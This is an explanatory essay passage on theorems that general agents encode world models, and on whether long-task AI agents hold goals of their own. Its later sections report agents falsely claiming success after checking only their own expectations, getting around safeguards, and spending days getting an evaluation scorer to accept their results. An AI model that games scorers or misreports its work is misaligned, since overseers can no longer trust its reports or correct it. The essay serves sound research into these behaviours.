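In a follow-up, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, varied the goal instead of the environment. Their agent receives a goal along with its observations. A goal may be a single state to reach, a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If *P* is the true probability that an action in some state leads to some other state, the observer can estimate it from the agent's choices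 with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The experimenter again looks for the point where the agent switches. The mouse on the icy floor, for example, lands on the side it chose 75% of the time. An experimenter asks it to go right from the middle square 100 times and to achieve one of two results: landing on the right at most *k* times, or more than *k* times. A capable mouse aims for "more than *k*" when *k* is 60 and for "at most *k*" when *k* is 90. It switches at about 75, so an observer can infer how slippery the ice is.

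The table shows the largest possible error when *P* is 0.5.

| Longest sequence of subgoals (*n*) | Agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible | Agent succeeds at least 10% as often |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An error bound of 0.71 is uninformative for a probability of 0.5, since no estimate of that probability can be wrong by more than 0.5. But even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if it succeeds often enough at very long sequences.

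Task length matters here because Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals for the very next step without such a model. If a mouse goes right to be on the right a moment later, an observer learns only that going right is at least as good as going left. The chances of success could be 90% for right and 10% for left, or 2% and 1%.

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, a 2026 paper, extends the result to partly hidden environments and to randomness. Real agents also fail completely at some goals, which breaks the assumption about δ. Richens and colleagues still recovered the probabilities with a low average error from agents that failed in this way, in an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions.

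### Why a model of the world is not a goal

These theorems support part of Soares's argument, that an agent that can deal with many kinds of obstacle, or carry out long sequences of subgoals, must have learned a good deal about how its world works. The theorems don't show that the agent has a fixed goal.

Richens and colleagues compare the method in their 2025 theorem with planning, which derives a policy from an environment and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from an environment and a policy. Their method derives the environment from a policy and a goal, so the observer must already know the goal.

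The theorem also requires the agent to pursue whatever goal it receives, including opposite goals on different occasions. An agent that always steered toward the right-hand square would do badly when someone asked it to reach the left-hand one. The theorem therefore applies to the kind of system Christiano described, which is equally good at finding ways to achieve X or Y.

The 2024 theorem assumes, rather than proves, that the agent keeps one utility function throughout. The agent doesn't need a preference about how the world turns out, because its decisions can't affect the world. Someone can bet correctly on floods without caring whether the road floods. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility function of the variables in it, so a driver who needs the road dry and a vandal who wants it flooded could use the same model.

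An agent could also have a fixed goal. If δ is 0.1, it can give up a tenth of its chance of success on every request to pursue something else. Even if δ is 0, it can have preferences that never conflict with the requests, such as preferring one of two equally good routes.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous and that one can regard even a policy as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes the information in such a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent with a habit for every situation could still satisfy the theorem if the habits were good enough.

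### What current agents do

Soares's prediction is now easier to check. METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, says in its *June 2026 progress report* that agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. An agent that gave up at the first error message would fail at such tasks. If controllable wants count, it is hard to deny that these agents want to finish their tasks, at least while they are working on them. That fits Soares's first claim, but Christiano had already said the same about the simpler agents of 2023.

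Brown, Du Toit and colleagues suspected that abilities such as persistence and adaptability come before success at long tasks. In a small study, *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, they built simple tests of these abilities and compared the results with scores on SWE-bench, which measures how well a model fixes real software problems. Scores on a test of adaptability based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8.

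A correlation of 0.95 means that a straight line accounts for about 90% of the variation in scores. The correlation could arise because long tasks depend on adapting to obstacles, or because newer models are better at everything. Brown and colleagues call their results preliminary, and their predictions of SWE-bench scores had large error bars. The result also concerns adaptability, which an agent needs whether its target comes from the latest request or from a lasting preference.

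*Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested nine leading models on 69 programming tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's own earlier code. The models often passed individual steps but seldom completed a whole task. When agents failed, they had often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

A persistent agent can still score low on whole tasks. If it passes each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete 59% of five-step tasks and only 21% of fifteen-step tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) similarly cites evidence that accumulated errors can lower performance on long tasks, even in models that do well on short ones. Stopping without testing the code against the request could indicate that an agent wanted only to reach a point where it could report success, rather than to deliver working code. But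 the agent might also have stopped because it mistakenly believed the code worked.

Long tasks may also be hard because errors accumulate. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) models a long task as a series of steps, each of which can go wrong. In the simplest such model, an agent with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Halving the error rate doubles that length to 138 steps. Better agents would then succeed at longer tasks because they are more reliable, whether or not they want an outcome.

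Soares's point becomes relevant again when the agent can recover from errors. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten errors that would otherwise be fatal, it has an even chance of completing 693 steps instead of 69. To repair an error, it has to compare what happened with what was supposed to happen, so it needs some target. But that target could be the purpose of the single step, as described by the user or a written plan. The calculation is the same whether the agent has one target for the whole task or a new one for each step.

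Soares's second claim requires evidence of targets that nobody asked for. METR rates incidents by *overreach*, or how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by getting around a safeguard. Soares warned about this kind of obstacle removal. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in August 2026, METR and a partner organization found that agents in a security evaluation had worked for days to get the evaluation's scorer to accept their results.

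This fits Soares's claim that the target may differ from the assigned one. It fits at least as well with Christiano's expectation that the target will be reward or something close to it. It doesn't show that the length of the task produced the target. To test this, developers could train similar agents on short and long tasks, make them equally competent, and compare how often they target the scorer.

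Incidents alone don't show what the agents wanted. An agent may tamper with the scorer because it wants a high score, because it thinks the user asked for one, or because such behavior earned reward in training and became a habit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate which motives lay behind the most serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them. Researchers could test for misunderstanding by telling copies of the agent that the user wants the task done as written and will ignore the score. An agent that had only misunderstood the request should then leave the scorer alone.
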